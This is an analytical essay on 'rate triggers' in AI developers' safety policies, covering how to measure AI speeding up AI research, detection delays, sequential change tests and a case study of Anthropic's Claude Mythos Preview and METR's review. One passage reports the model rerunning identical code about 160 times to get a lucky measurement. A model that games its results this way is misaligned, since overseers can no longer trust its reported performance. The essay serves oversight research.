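A small model can appear to have needed little computing power for its ability when the developer used much of the computing power behind that ability on other models. The developer may have trained it on the outputs of a large model, a practice known as distillation, or on text that other models have written. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, but companies often don't say which models are distilled.

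The software around a model, called a scaffold, also affects what the model can do. When METR moved to new testing software, it compared five models on both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse on the new one, while the other three showed no clear difference, so a company couldn't apply the same correction to every model. Davidson wants measurements of software progress to include prompts, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning (further training for particular uses). That seems right, because AI could speed up work on any of them. But the company would then have to estimate how much larger a training run would need to be to match the gain from a better scaffold, and the answer will differ from task to task.

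### Growth in effective compute

Effective compute combines actual computing power with algorithmic efficiency. A developer knows from its own records how fast its computing power is growing and can update that figure after every training run, while outsiders have to estimate it. Both have to estimate efficiency, so the combined figure is no more certain than that estimate.

Growth in effective compute can also be estimated from the capability index, by calculating how much extra computing power would have produced a year's gain of 0.55 units. Ho and colleagues' average figure for the effect of computing power implies that effective compute grows about 26-fold a year, not far from Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold. The figure from the LLaMA 2 models implies about 16-fold, and the one from LLaMA 3.1 about 98-fold. Anthropic's 2024 clause required squaring the yearly factor, which puts the threshold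 between roughly 240-fold and 9,600-fold, depending on which model family's figure is used.

A company can avoid this by counting how many times effective compute doubles in a year and comparing this with the baseline. The uncertain conversion factor then cancels, provided it has not changed between the two periods. But if the company derived effective compute from the index, this is the same test as comparing slopes on the index. Effective compute is more useful afterwards, for distinguishing a real acceleration in research from a burst of spending.

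### Acceleration depends on the scale

Suppose the time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months. It reaches 4 hours after 14 months and 16 hours after 28 months. The horizon grows by 3 hours in the first 14 months and by 12 hours in the next 14, so progress measured in hours becomes four times as fast. But the horizon doubles twice in each period, so progress measured in doublings is steady. Given the same models and test results, a trigger set at twice the earlier pace would fire only if progress were measured in hours.

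Unlike a rate trigger, a level trigger does not depend on the choice of scale, because a change of scale alters the relative sizes of the gaps between models but not the order of the models. A threshold of 16 hours is the same as a threshold of four doublings from one hour, so the same model crosses both on the same day.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes this a general objection to claims about the speed of AI progress. Such claims need an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, just as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale. Epoch says that a ten-point increase on its index should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this follows from the curve shape its method assumes.

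*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found direct evidence of uneven spacing in METR's data. METR had assumed that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. The paper instead let difficulty vary freely with task length, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

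METR estimates a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Between those releases, frontier models moved through the whole easy part of the range. A baseline from those years therefore probably overstates the normal pace, and a rate trigger that uses it would fire late.

 

Lewis's objection is decisive only if a trigger has to measure how much better AI has become. A trigger can have the more modest aim of detecting a break from an earlier pattern. The natural scale for this is one on which progress was steady before AI contributed much to research. METR found that steady doubling fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line in hours did, which favours counting doublings. If the trend then bends upwards, something has changed, even if nobody can say how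 much faster AI is improving in any deeper sense.

A trigger worded as "two years of progress in one" still requires someone to decide which new gains are as large as two years of old ones. Measuring the computing power needed to reach a fixed capability comes closer to avoiding this problem, because capability stays the same and computing power has real units.

### Criteria for choosing a measure

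The measure should match the kind of progress the clause covers. A clause about overall capabilities, like Anthropic's, should use a capability index, while one about software progress, like Davidson's, should use the computing power needed to reach a fixed capability, with later gains included as far as possible.

Whoever writes the trigger should fix the scale and the version of the test in advance. If the scale is left open, a company that wants to avoid stopping can pick one on which the recent trend is straight, and a critic can pick one on which it bends upward. The baseline and the recent pace should come from the same benchmarks or tasks, and if these change, the company should recalculate both periods.

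The test also needs to be hard enough that the most capable models can still improve their scores. Epoch calculates its specialised indices only for models that score between 5% and 95% on at least two relevant benchmarks, and a trigger could include a similar rule, preferably a stricter one. The trigger should also state what happens when the test no longer meets that rule. If an unusable measurement counts as "not met", the trigger stops working just when models become too capable for the tests. It would be safer to require a fallback test, or to treat the trigger as met until the company has a better test.

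Finally, someone outside the company should be able to repeat the calculation. Public indices allow this for released models, but the first signs of acceleration are likely to appear in models that only the company can use. Outside access alone may not be enough. METR was able to publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

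No candidate does well on every criterion. For a rate trigger, a capability index with a fixed set of benchmarks seems the best main measure, because it draws on many tests and costs little to update. The company's own records of computing power could serve as a check on software progress. The time horizon is better suited to a level trigger, because a regulator cannot tell what a model can do from an index score of 160 but can get at least a rough idea from a horizon of two months of skilled work.

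## Calculating how late a rate trigger fires

Even with a perfect measure, a rate trigger fires only some time after progress speeds up, because it adds up the progress made over a past period, and at first most of that period lies before the speed-up. For the rule Davidson proposed, simple arithmetic gives the length of the delay and, more usefully, how much progress the company makes during it.

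### Three years of progress in 18 months

The rule fires when a company makes three years' worth of software progress within 18 months. Suppose the company has been moving at exactly the baseline pace, so that each month brings one month's worth of progress, and the pace then jumps to k times that. After t months at the new pace, the latest 18 months consist of 18 − t slow months and t fast ones. The progress made in them, in months' worth, is

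$$(18-t)+kt = 18+(k-1)t$$

The rule requires 36, so it fires when

$$t=\frac{18}{k-1}$$

By then the company has made 18k/(k − 1) months' worth of progress since the jump.

| New pace (k) | Months until the rule fires | Months' worth of progress since the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 36 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 |

A bigger jump shortens the wait far more than it reduces the progress made during it. That progress never falls below 18 months' worth, because the slow months can supply at most 18 of the required 36 and the rest has to come after the jump. If the pace doubles, the company makes three years' worth of progress before the rule fires. Davidson compares progress on that scale to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without using more computing power for training.

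The row for a tripling shows a problem, because Davidson puts the danger line there. If the pace jumps straight to triple, the rule fires nine months after the company crosses that line, which is why Davidson pairs the rule with a test of what new models can do. A jump to less than double the normal pace never triggers the rule. At 1.9 times the normal pace, a company could keep making 34.2 months' worth of progress every 18 months indefinitely without reaching the 36 months' worth that the rule requires.

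All this assumes the company was at the baseline pace before the jump. If it was already moving at 1.5 times that pace, a jump to three times the baseline triggers the rule after six months instead of nine.

### The six-month variant and the gap between measurements

Davidson would accept a shorter period if AI is "highly likely" to be the cause, and not just plausibly the cause. The rule then fires on one year's worth of progress in six months. Replacing 18 with 6 in the formulas cuts both the delay and the progress made during it to a third. (The same formula applies to Anthropic's "two years in one", with 12 in place of 18, if Anthropic waits to observe the progress instead of acting on what it expects.)

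Measuring progress every two months, as Davidson recommends, adds up to two months to the delay, or one month on average, because the company doesn't learn that the trigger condition has been met until its next measurement. The low end of each range below assumes a measurement on the day the condition is met, and the high end assumes one just before that day.

| New pace | 18-month rule: delay in months | Months' worth of progress | Six-month variant: delay in months | Months' worth of progress |
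|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18–20 | 36–40 | 6–8 | 12–16 |
| 3 | 9–11 | 27–33 | 3–5 | 9–15 |
| 5 | 4.5–6.5 | 22.5–32.5 | 1.5–3.5 | 7.5–17.5 |
| 10 | 2–4 | 20–40 | 0.7–2.7 | 7–27 |

If the pace of progress doubles, the gap between measurements makes little difference. At ten times the normal pace, the gap can double the progress made before the 18-month rule fires, and quadruple it for the variant. A company worried about very fast acceleration should measure more often, whichever version it uses. It can do so with its internal models, but outsiders can't measure much more often than Davidson's two months, because new records are too infrequent. In data from Epoch AI, 13 reasoning models set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks.

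The variant's weakness is that a single lucky advance worth six months of normal progress can set it off, even if the pace then returns to normal. The 18-month rule needs an advance worth 18 months. On Epoch's trend lines, the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024 almost five points above the trend for other models, which was then rising by about 6 points a year, so the one-off gain was worth roughly nine months' progress. Applied to this index, the variant would have fired at once. The 18-month rule would have fired in spring 2025, because the gains after that first step also came at more than twice the old pace.

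These dates rely on a baseline calculated in hindsight, and the index counts growth in computing power as well as software. AI probably contributed little to the research behind reasoning models, so Davidson's condition about the cause should have stopped both versions from firing. Without that condition, one version would have raised a false alarm immediately and the other seven months later.

### OpenAI's clause waits for a fixed time

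The lagging indicator in OpenAI's framework requires five times the 2024 pace "sustainably for several months". If "several" means six, OpenAI will have made 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it has to halt. At OpenAI's example speed of four weeks per generation, those six months would include about six generations, each as large a step as the one from o1 to o3. If "several" means three, OpenAI will have made 15 months' worth of progress, or about three such steps.

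The critique that called this clause too late put the figure at roughly three years. It also took "several" to mean six months and assumed that the pace rises to five times normal and then stays there. Six months at that pace gives only two and a half years, so the three-year figure is either rounded up or includes progress made while the pace was rising. Two months of rising pace, averaging three times normal, would add the missing half-year. Assuming a steady pace favours OpenAI, because the total will be higher if progress keeps accelerating during the six months.

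Davidson's rule fires sooner the faster progress gets, but OpenAI's clause always waits for the same number of months. At ten times the normal pace, six months bring five years' worth of progress, compared with 20 months' worth under Davidson's rule. At four times the normal pace the clause never fires, and OpenAI could make four years' worth of progress every year without meeting it. OpenAI's clause does come out ahead in one case. If "several" means three and the pace jumps to exactly five times normal, it fires after three months, while Davidson's main rule takes four and a half. (The units differ somewhat, since a new generation of models also benefits from extra computing power and Davidson counts only software.)

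### Measurement error can hide a doubling for months

The calculation so far assumes perfect measurements. Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, or 1.2 points a month, so doubling the pace would add an extra 1.2 points a month. For the best recent models, Epoch's 90% interval extends about 3 points in each direction. The extra gain would therefore take between two and three months to equal the margin of error in one model's score.

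Apart from measurement error, models also scatter around the trend because some releases are better than others. Epoch combines both sources of uncertainty in a band that should contain the next record-setting model nine times out of ten. Its trend line ends with a model released on 9 June 2026. If the pace had doubled on that day, a typical new record would not have reached the top of the band, and so looked unusual, until about 12 November, five months later.

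A real result came in at almost exactly that point. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, a new record. The September trend line gives 168 for that date, with a band from 164.5 to 174. A doubling in June would have produced this score, but a model should also score that high about one time in twenty if nothing has changed, so one score can't settle whether the doubling happened. The comparison assumes that Epoch's later updates have not shifted the scale.

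Acceleration is harder to detect with a trigger that covers only software. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that software progress accounts for a little over half of the index's yearly gain. If the pace of software progress doubles and growth in computing power stays the same, the index gains only about 0.6 extra points a month. A typical record would then take about a year to reach the top of Epoch's band, if the band keeps widening as it does now.

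The acceleration of 2024 took even longer to establish. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% speed-up to April 2024, but it includes a model released in November 2025, so it appeared at least 19 months after the speed-up. Nobody was running a trigger, and an analyst looking for a change could have found it sooner, though not immediately. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024, five months after the break, would still have underestimated the following year's progress. Two years after the break, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but several curves fitted each measure about equally well, so Epoch could not determine exactly how fast progress had become.

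### Sequential change detection

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly an automatic method could detect an acceleration. They simulated AI progress with a sudden acceleration, generated benchmark scores from it, estimated capabilities from those scores, and fitted a trend line with one bend to the estimates. The method reported an acceleration if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set factor. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the standard level made detection take about four times as long, while the size of the acceleration had little effect on detection time.

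The method's delay of two to three months is short, but it often gives false alarms. In simulations with steady progress, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. A company could not reasonably halt development on such evidence. Ho and colleagues recommend the method only for flagging possible accelerations to investigate, and suggest that ideas from sequential testing could make it more reliable.

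Sequential testing is the branch of statistics for data that arrives one observation at a time. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes the central problem as a conflict between two errors, since a "trigger-happy" method stops too often before anything has changed and a cautious one takes too long to stop after a real change. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed measuring these errors by the average time until a false alarm and the average time until detection, and introduced a method now called the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM.

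The test keeps a running score, W, of the evidence that a change has happened. After the nth measurement, the score is

$$W_n=\max(0,\;W_{n-1}+\ell_n)$$

where ℓ is the logarithm of a ratio: how likely the measurement would be after the change, divided by how likely it would be without one. Measurements that fit the new pace better raise the score, and those that fit the old pace better lower it. The score can't go below zero, so a long stretch of normal progress does not build up a debt that later evidence has to pay off. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

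*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of its typical variation after 500 observations. The change is not visible in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, the test detects the change 60 observations after it happens. With a threshold of 1, the test would have reacted much faster but also given a false alarm at observation 112.

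Suppose a company applies the test to a capability index every two months. The index normally gains 2.3 points between measurements and would gain 4.7 if the pace doubled. The measured gain is typically off by 2.3 points, which is close to what Epoch's intervals imply. A measured gain of 3.5 points, halfway between the two paces, leaves the score unchanged, while a gain of 5.8 raises it by 1 and a gain of 1.2 lowers it by 1. After the pace doubles, the score rises by 0.5 per measurement on average. With a threshold of about 2.4, the company would detect a doubling after about ten months and have a false alarm roughly once in ten years. Lowering the threshold to about 1 cuts the delay to about five months but increases false alarms to roughly one every two years.

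The size of the error affects the delay even more. If false alarms stay at one in ten years, halving the error cuts the delay from ten months to about four, while doubling it extends the delay to about two years. The trigger therefore depends on good error estimates, since a company that underestimates its errors will set the threshold too low. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change Epoch made to its method that is intended to make the index's error estimates more reliable.

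Even with realistic noise, the cumulative-sum test detects a doubling in the pace of progress in ten months, while Davidson's main rule takes 18 months with perfect data. Davidson's rule requires progress to average double the normal pace over the whole period, but the cumulative-sum test only measures whether recent progress fits the doubled pace better than the normal one. It also uses past measurements, which are left out when the latest model is checked against Epoch's band. Lorden showed that when false alarms are very rare, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a meaningfully shorter worst-case average delay, and later work proved that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal.

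The proof assumes that the errors are independent and that the tester knows how the data behave before and after the change. AI progress fits neither assumption well. Successive gains share a measurement, so an error that inflates one shrinks the next, and nobody knows in advance what the faster pace will be. The test also can't distinguish a lasting acceleration from a lucky breakthrough, at least until later measurements bring the score back down. Davidson's long period protects better against this mistake, but a company could also run the cumulative-sum test with little extra work, since it needs only the measurements the company already makes.

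### When acceleration is gradual

A sudden jump is the worst case for a rate trigger. Ho and colleagues note that a real acceleration may be more continuous than the single break they simulated. If so, a trigger with a low factor can fire before the dangerous pace arrives. This is the best objection to the calculation above, but its strength depends on how gradual the acceleration is.

Suppose first that the pace grows by half each year, so it doubles after about 20 months and triples after 32.5. Davidson's main rule responds to the average pace over the past 18 months, which lags behind the current pace, so it fires at 29 months instead of 20. By then the current pace is 2.7 times normal, and the time left before it triples is three and a half months minus the gap between measurements.

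In the faster example from Chan and colleagues, the pace doubles after nine and a half months and triples about three months later. The curve 1/(1 − t/19), with t in months, closely matches their figures. On this curve, Davidson's main rule fires after almost 16 months, when the pace is nearly six times normal. The rule was supposed to warn of a tripling, but it fires three months after the pace triples, even though the pace rises without any sudden jump.

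The table gives the same calculation for four versions of the rule, before adding the delay of up to two months between measurements.

| The rule fires when progress averages | Pace grows by half each year | Faster example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal over 18 months | 3.5 months before the tripling | 3 months after it |
| 2 times normal over 6 months | 9 months before | 2 weeks before |
| 1.5 times normal over 18 months | 12 months before | Nearly 2 weeks after |
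| 1.5 times normal over 6 months | 17.5 months before | 3.5 months before |

A lower factor and a shorter period both make the trigger fire earlier, and in the faster example only the two together leave useful time. But that combination is also the most sensitive to errors in the index. If the index normally rises 7 points in six months, the trigger fires at a rise of 10.5 points. With errors as large as those on Epoch's index, steady progress would appear to cross that threshold in about one check out of ten, so a company checking every two months should expect a false alarm within its first two years. Requiring double the normal pace over six months would reduce false alarms to about one check in 200.

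## The Claude Mythos Preview trend break as a test of a rate trigger

Anthropic began measuring a slope ratio in April 2026. On some settings, the first result was high enough to fire a trigger set at double the normal pace. The result came from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the jump and that the model had not crossed its threshold. Seven months later, METR estimated that progress at the company was running at about twice the old pace, mostly because of AI. The April reading could have been a false alarm or an early warning, depending on what happened during those seven months.

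### How Anthropic measured the slope

In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic plotted its models' scores on AECI, its version of Epoch's index, against time. It kept only the models that set a new record, each in its best-scoring configuration. It then fitted one straight line before a breakpoint and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

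The ratio of the pace after the break to the pace before it was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the break was placed. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. A trigger set at a ratio of 2 would have fired on the second calculation but not the first.

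The higher figure depends on a single model, because Mythos Preview was the only one to set a record after Opus 4.6. It came two months later, in which time the old trend would have added about 2.6 points, so any model that scored 2.6 points above the old trend on that date would have doubled the slope. The ratio also depends on the date, and would have been about 2.9 instead of 4.3 if Anthropic had announced the same model a month later.

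Anthropic acknowledged that it had few data points (only eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6), but argued that the old trend had been steady enough for a real departure to stand out. It described the ratio as relatively stable when it left out families of benchmarks or groups of models, yet concluded that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. It also rebuilt the index as it would have looked at each past release, to see whether every new model had looked like a trend break at the time. That is the right check for false alarms, but Anthropic gave no figures for it. Its greatest doubt was about the choice of benchmarks, few of which were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely.

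Anthropic intended the slope ratio mainly to rule out acceleration, reasoning that AI cannot have sped up capabilities progress if progress as a whole has not sped up. This doesn't quite work for the version of its policy then in force, which compared progress with the pace expected without AI. AI could double that pace while the trend stayed straight. The problem did not arise in April, because the trend had bent and Anthropic had to explain why.

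### Anthropic's four reasons for finding no AI-caused doubling

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and was satisfied that they had made those advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. It shared more details with outside reviewers. Interviews are a good way to find out who had an idea, but they are worse at detecting help spread across many small tasks, such as quicker debugging that let a researcher try twice as many ideas before one worked.

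The second reason matters most for designing a rate trigger. The slope up to a new model reflects how much earlier models helped to build it. Mythos Preview's own contribution could appear only in its successors, so Anthropic argued that even if AI had caused the bend, "the model it would implicate is not the one we are assessing".

Anthropic is right about the timing, and Anterola and colleagues describe the same lag for their own rate trigger. But if earlier, weaker models had already doubled the pace of research, a stronger model doing the same work would presumably keep it at least that high. The lag is therefore reassuring only if something other than AI caused the bend, and that conclusion comes entirely from the interviews. The lag also means that a straight trend line would not have shown that the new model won't speed up progress. A company has to forecast a model's effect on the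 pace of progress or wait for the models it helps to build.

Anthropic's forecast relied on a survey in which technical staff reported getting about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as without AI. Research also needs computing power to test ideas, so Anthropic estimated that this uplift sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two, and that doubling the pace would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that the survey mostly captured "vibes", and asked Anthropic to publish its modelling or have a third party review it.

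Later evidence has weakened this third reason. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, put the uplift needed for a doubling at perhaps 10 times, and noted that Anthropic's staff were by then informally reporting about 12 times. If a doubling actually required 40 times, Anthropic would still have been well short of one in the autumn, which is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate.

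Finally, Anthropic looked into several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it followed up only positive claims and so would have missed help that nobody noticed. Reliable execution can also speed up research a great deal even if AI makes no discoveries, so this reason bears more on whether AI can replace researchers than on how much it speeds them up.

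Anthropic gave more weight to its daily use of Mythos Preview than to any of the four. In that use, the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff, especially senior ones. Of 18 people in another internal survey, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. In one of Anthropic's examples of poor judgement, the model ran about 160 more experiments after finishing an optimisation task, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement.

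That is good evidence about Anthropic's level clause but weaker evidence about the rate clause, because a model could speed up research through a few narrow skills. Anthropic considered this unlikely and expected such skills to be obvious if they existed. It held its overall conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

### Opus 4.7 and the models that followed

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. According to its system card, Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the trend line through Opus 4.6, within the normal error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line. If the pace of all of Anthropic's research had doubled at Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 should have been about 5 points above the line too.

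This fits a one-time upward shift better than a lasting change of pace. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model, and a company can make such a large increase in size only occasionally. But Opus 4.7 came out too soon to show what Mythos Preview would contribute to later research. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, only seven weeks before Opus 4.7's release.

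Opus 4.7 also had no effect on the slope ratio, because it did not set a record. The method is flawed because it keeps an unusually strong model in the calculation but drops the ordinary models that follow, so evidence against an acceleration cannot lower the ratio until another model sets a record. A trigger could avoid this by also tracking each size of model separately. Anthropic's estimate of the baseline slope, up to Opus 4.6, also fell from 15.7 points a year to 13.6 in the Opus 4.7 card nine days later.

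More models followed, including Mythos 5 in June, Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. On 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) still reported no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the company's internal measures. That wording does not rule out a temporary jump.

The same card also contains evidence against size as the full explanation. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on many tests three weeks after Mythos 5.1 appeared, whereas in April the Opus model had been nearly 5 points behind. If size alone explained that gap, it should have persisted. It may have closed because research on the Opus line had sped up too, but Anthropic could also have closed it by training Opus 5.5 on the outputs of a Mythos model.

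Anthropic was less certain in private than in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. With the estimate so close to 2, the public statement was technically correct but told readers very little.

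Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's slope ratio of 1.9, published on 5 November, had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone could still be consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace, but the internal models made that explanation untenable and raised the estimate to 1.9 from the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

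They did not rule out a step altogether. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph without the Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fitted the data quite well. On that reading, Anthropic's pace had clearly risen but had not doubled. There are too few models to distinguish a single bend from a jump plus a smaller bend, though a trigger set at 2 would fire only for the single bend.

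METR's later slope was about 29 points a year, almost the same as the 28.8 Anthropic had calculated in April with the break at Opus 4.5. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the April figure rested on only two later records and Anthropic has since refitted the index. Still, the measured pace hardly changed between April and November. The main change was in the explanation, since Anthropic had attributed the identifiable gains to human research, while METR now guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

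### Whether Anthropic was only catching up

Epoch AI's public index shows little sign of a second acceleration. Epoch dates the earlier one to the arrival of reasoning models, when companies also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. The trend has been straight since then, and Fable 5.2's record in November does not establish a new bend. On an index built from one coding benchmark, WeirdML V2, Epoch found no acceleration at all, perhaps because models get only five attempts and no outside tools.

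Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* asked in the spring whether Mythos Preview had broken the public trend. Epoch had not yet published an official score, and outside estimates put the model roughly on trend. Those estimates seem to have started from Anthropic's own AECI figures, so they are not independent evidence. A model can also be on the industry trend but well above its developer's own trend if the developer had been behind.

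In November the blogger nostalgebraist made this argument more specific in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose slope roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not change. Anthropic's slope then roughly doubled in late 2025, a change visible in Epoch's public index without internal data. Nobody attributes OpenAI's speed-up to AI coding agents, because they were not good enough in 2024. If each company sped up once, by about the same factor, Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later.

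This explains why the industry's frontier did not speed up fourfold, and it is consistent with METR's view that factors other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. The disagreement is over why progress is still fast. Cotra reads METR as saying that AI automation is now probably the main reason, even if a mixture of causes started the acceleration.

By nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's slope stayed high after the 2024 break without much help from AI, so Anthropic's could as well. This weakens the argument that gains from a single new technique should run out within a year, leaving AI as the most likely cause of the continued pace. METR had other grounds for its judgement, but Anthropic redacted them, and METR concedes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

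METR also found a smaller speed-up of 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A late adopter catching up would produce the same pattern.

The one bend publicly visible so far is compatible with both explanations, but they imply different trends from here. If Anthropic adopted a better method late, its progress should continue in a straight line at the new slope. If AI is speeding up the research, and better AI speeds it up more, the line should keep getting steeper. Anthropic now holds the industry's records, so any further acceleration in its progress should also bend Epoch's public index.

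### What a trigger would have done

Different rules give different results on the same data. The table applies several of them to Anthropic's index, including the averaging rules that Davidson proposed for software progress. Except in the first row, the April column uses Anthropic's slopes with the break at Opus 4.5. The November column uses METR's central estimate.

| Rule | April 2026 | November 2026 |
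|---|---|---|
| Slope ratio above 2, break at the last record before the newest model | 4.3: fires | Not published |
| Slope ratio above 2, break in autumn 2025 | 1.86: does not fire | 1.9: does not fire |
| Progress averages 2 times normal over 18 months | 1.2: does not fire | 1.6: does not fire |
| Progress averages 2 times normal over 6 months | 1.6: does not fire | 1.9: does not fire |
| Progress averages 1.5 times normal over 6 months | 1.6: fires | 1.9: fires |

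If Anthropic's pace stays at 1.9 times normal, the only rule set at 2 that can fire is the one in the first row, which a single strong model can set off. The rule set at 1.5 over six months would have fired in April, and METR's estimate suggests it would have been right about the pace. But it is also the rule most likely to give false alarms, and it could not have shown what caused the faster pace.

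If Anthropic had halted development in April because of the 4.3, it would have stopped work on Mythos 5 and every later model over one high score, at a time when its best evidence pointed to human research. By its own policy's test, this would probably have been a false alarm. Waiting avoided that and replaced a slope that depended on one model with a slope based on several.

But even after the wait, 2 was still well inside METR's interval, so a company that required confidence in a doubling would still have been waiting. At METR's estimated pace, Anthropic gained about 17 points in the seven months between the two readings, a gain that would previously have taken more than 13 months. Cotra concluded in November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She quotes the company's filing as stating only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which is weaker than Zinner's account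 of the filing suggests.

Besides halting or waiting, Anthropic could have brought in outside investigators. METR's investigation took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, so if the April reading had obliged Anthropic to admit investigators at once, they could have finished in late June. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Investigators in June would have had fewer models to study and might well have reached no firm answer. But an investigation is far less disruptive than a halt, so Anthropic could reasonably have started one on evidence as thin as a single model.

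## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

A company needs several new models to get a meaningful slope ratio, and the ratio doesn't explain why the slope changed. The company can instead estimate its progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI progress runs because of AI's help. The multiplier describes current progress, so the company can estimate it without waiting for a trend. In March 2026, within weeks of getting Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated its effect on their work, when most of the models they would build with its help were still months away.

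The multiplier also helps explain why progress has sped up. If the pace of progress has doubled but AI accounts for a factor of only 1.3, something else must account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. Companies can't observe what the pace would be without AI, so they have to estimate the multiplier from figures that are easier to collect, such as the time AI saves on a task.

### From a faster task to faster progress

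The speed-up on a task is the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. In an example from Anthropic, Claude took about two hours to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing, which would normally have taken an engineer two to three days. That is a speed-up of roughly ten in working hours.

Productivity uplift covers all of a researcher's work, including the parts AI cannot do. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

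$$\text{uplift}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If AI speeds up half the work tenfold, the uplift is 1.8. Even if AI did that half instantly, the uplift would be only 2, because the other half would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. To reach an uplift of 5, AI would have to speed up nearly 90% of the work tenfold.

Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments to run, so progress speeds up by less than their uplift. Redwood Research proposes a rough formula for this, in which U is the uplift:

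$$\text{progress multiplier}=\tfrac{2}{3}\,U^{0.55}+\tfrac{1}{3}$$

Two-thirds of AI progress comes from software and a third from larger training runs. If the computing power for experiments stays the same, an uplift of 4 makes software research about 2.15 times as fast. Faster research does not speed up the progress that comes from larger training runs, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast.

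Redwood Research defines uplift strictly, as how much faster everyone at the company would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it. Hiring four times as many people would help less than making everyone four times as fast, since colleagues must coordinate and often wait for one another. The exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and Redwood Research finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, an uplift of 4 gives a multiplier from 1.3 to 2.1, so the choice of exponent alone could determine whether a trigger set at 2 fires.

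### How much uplift it takes to double progress

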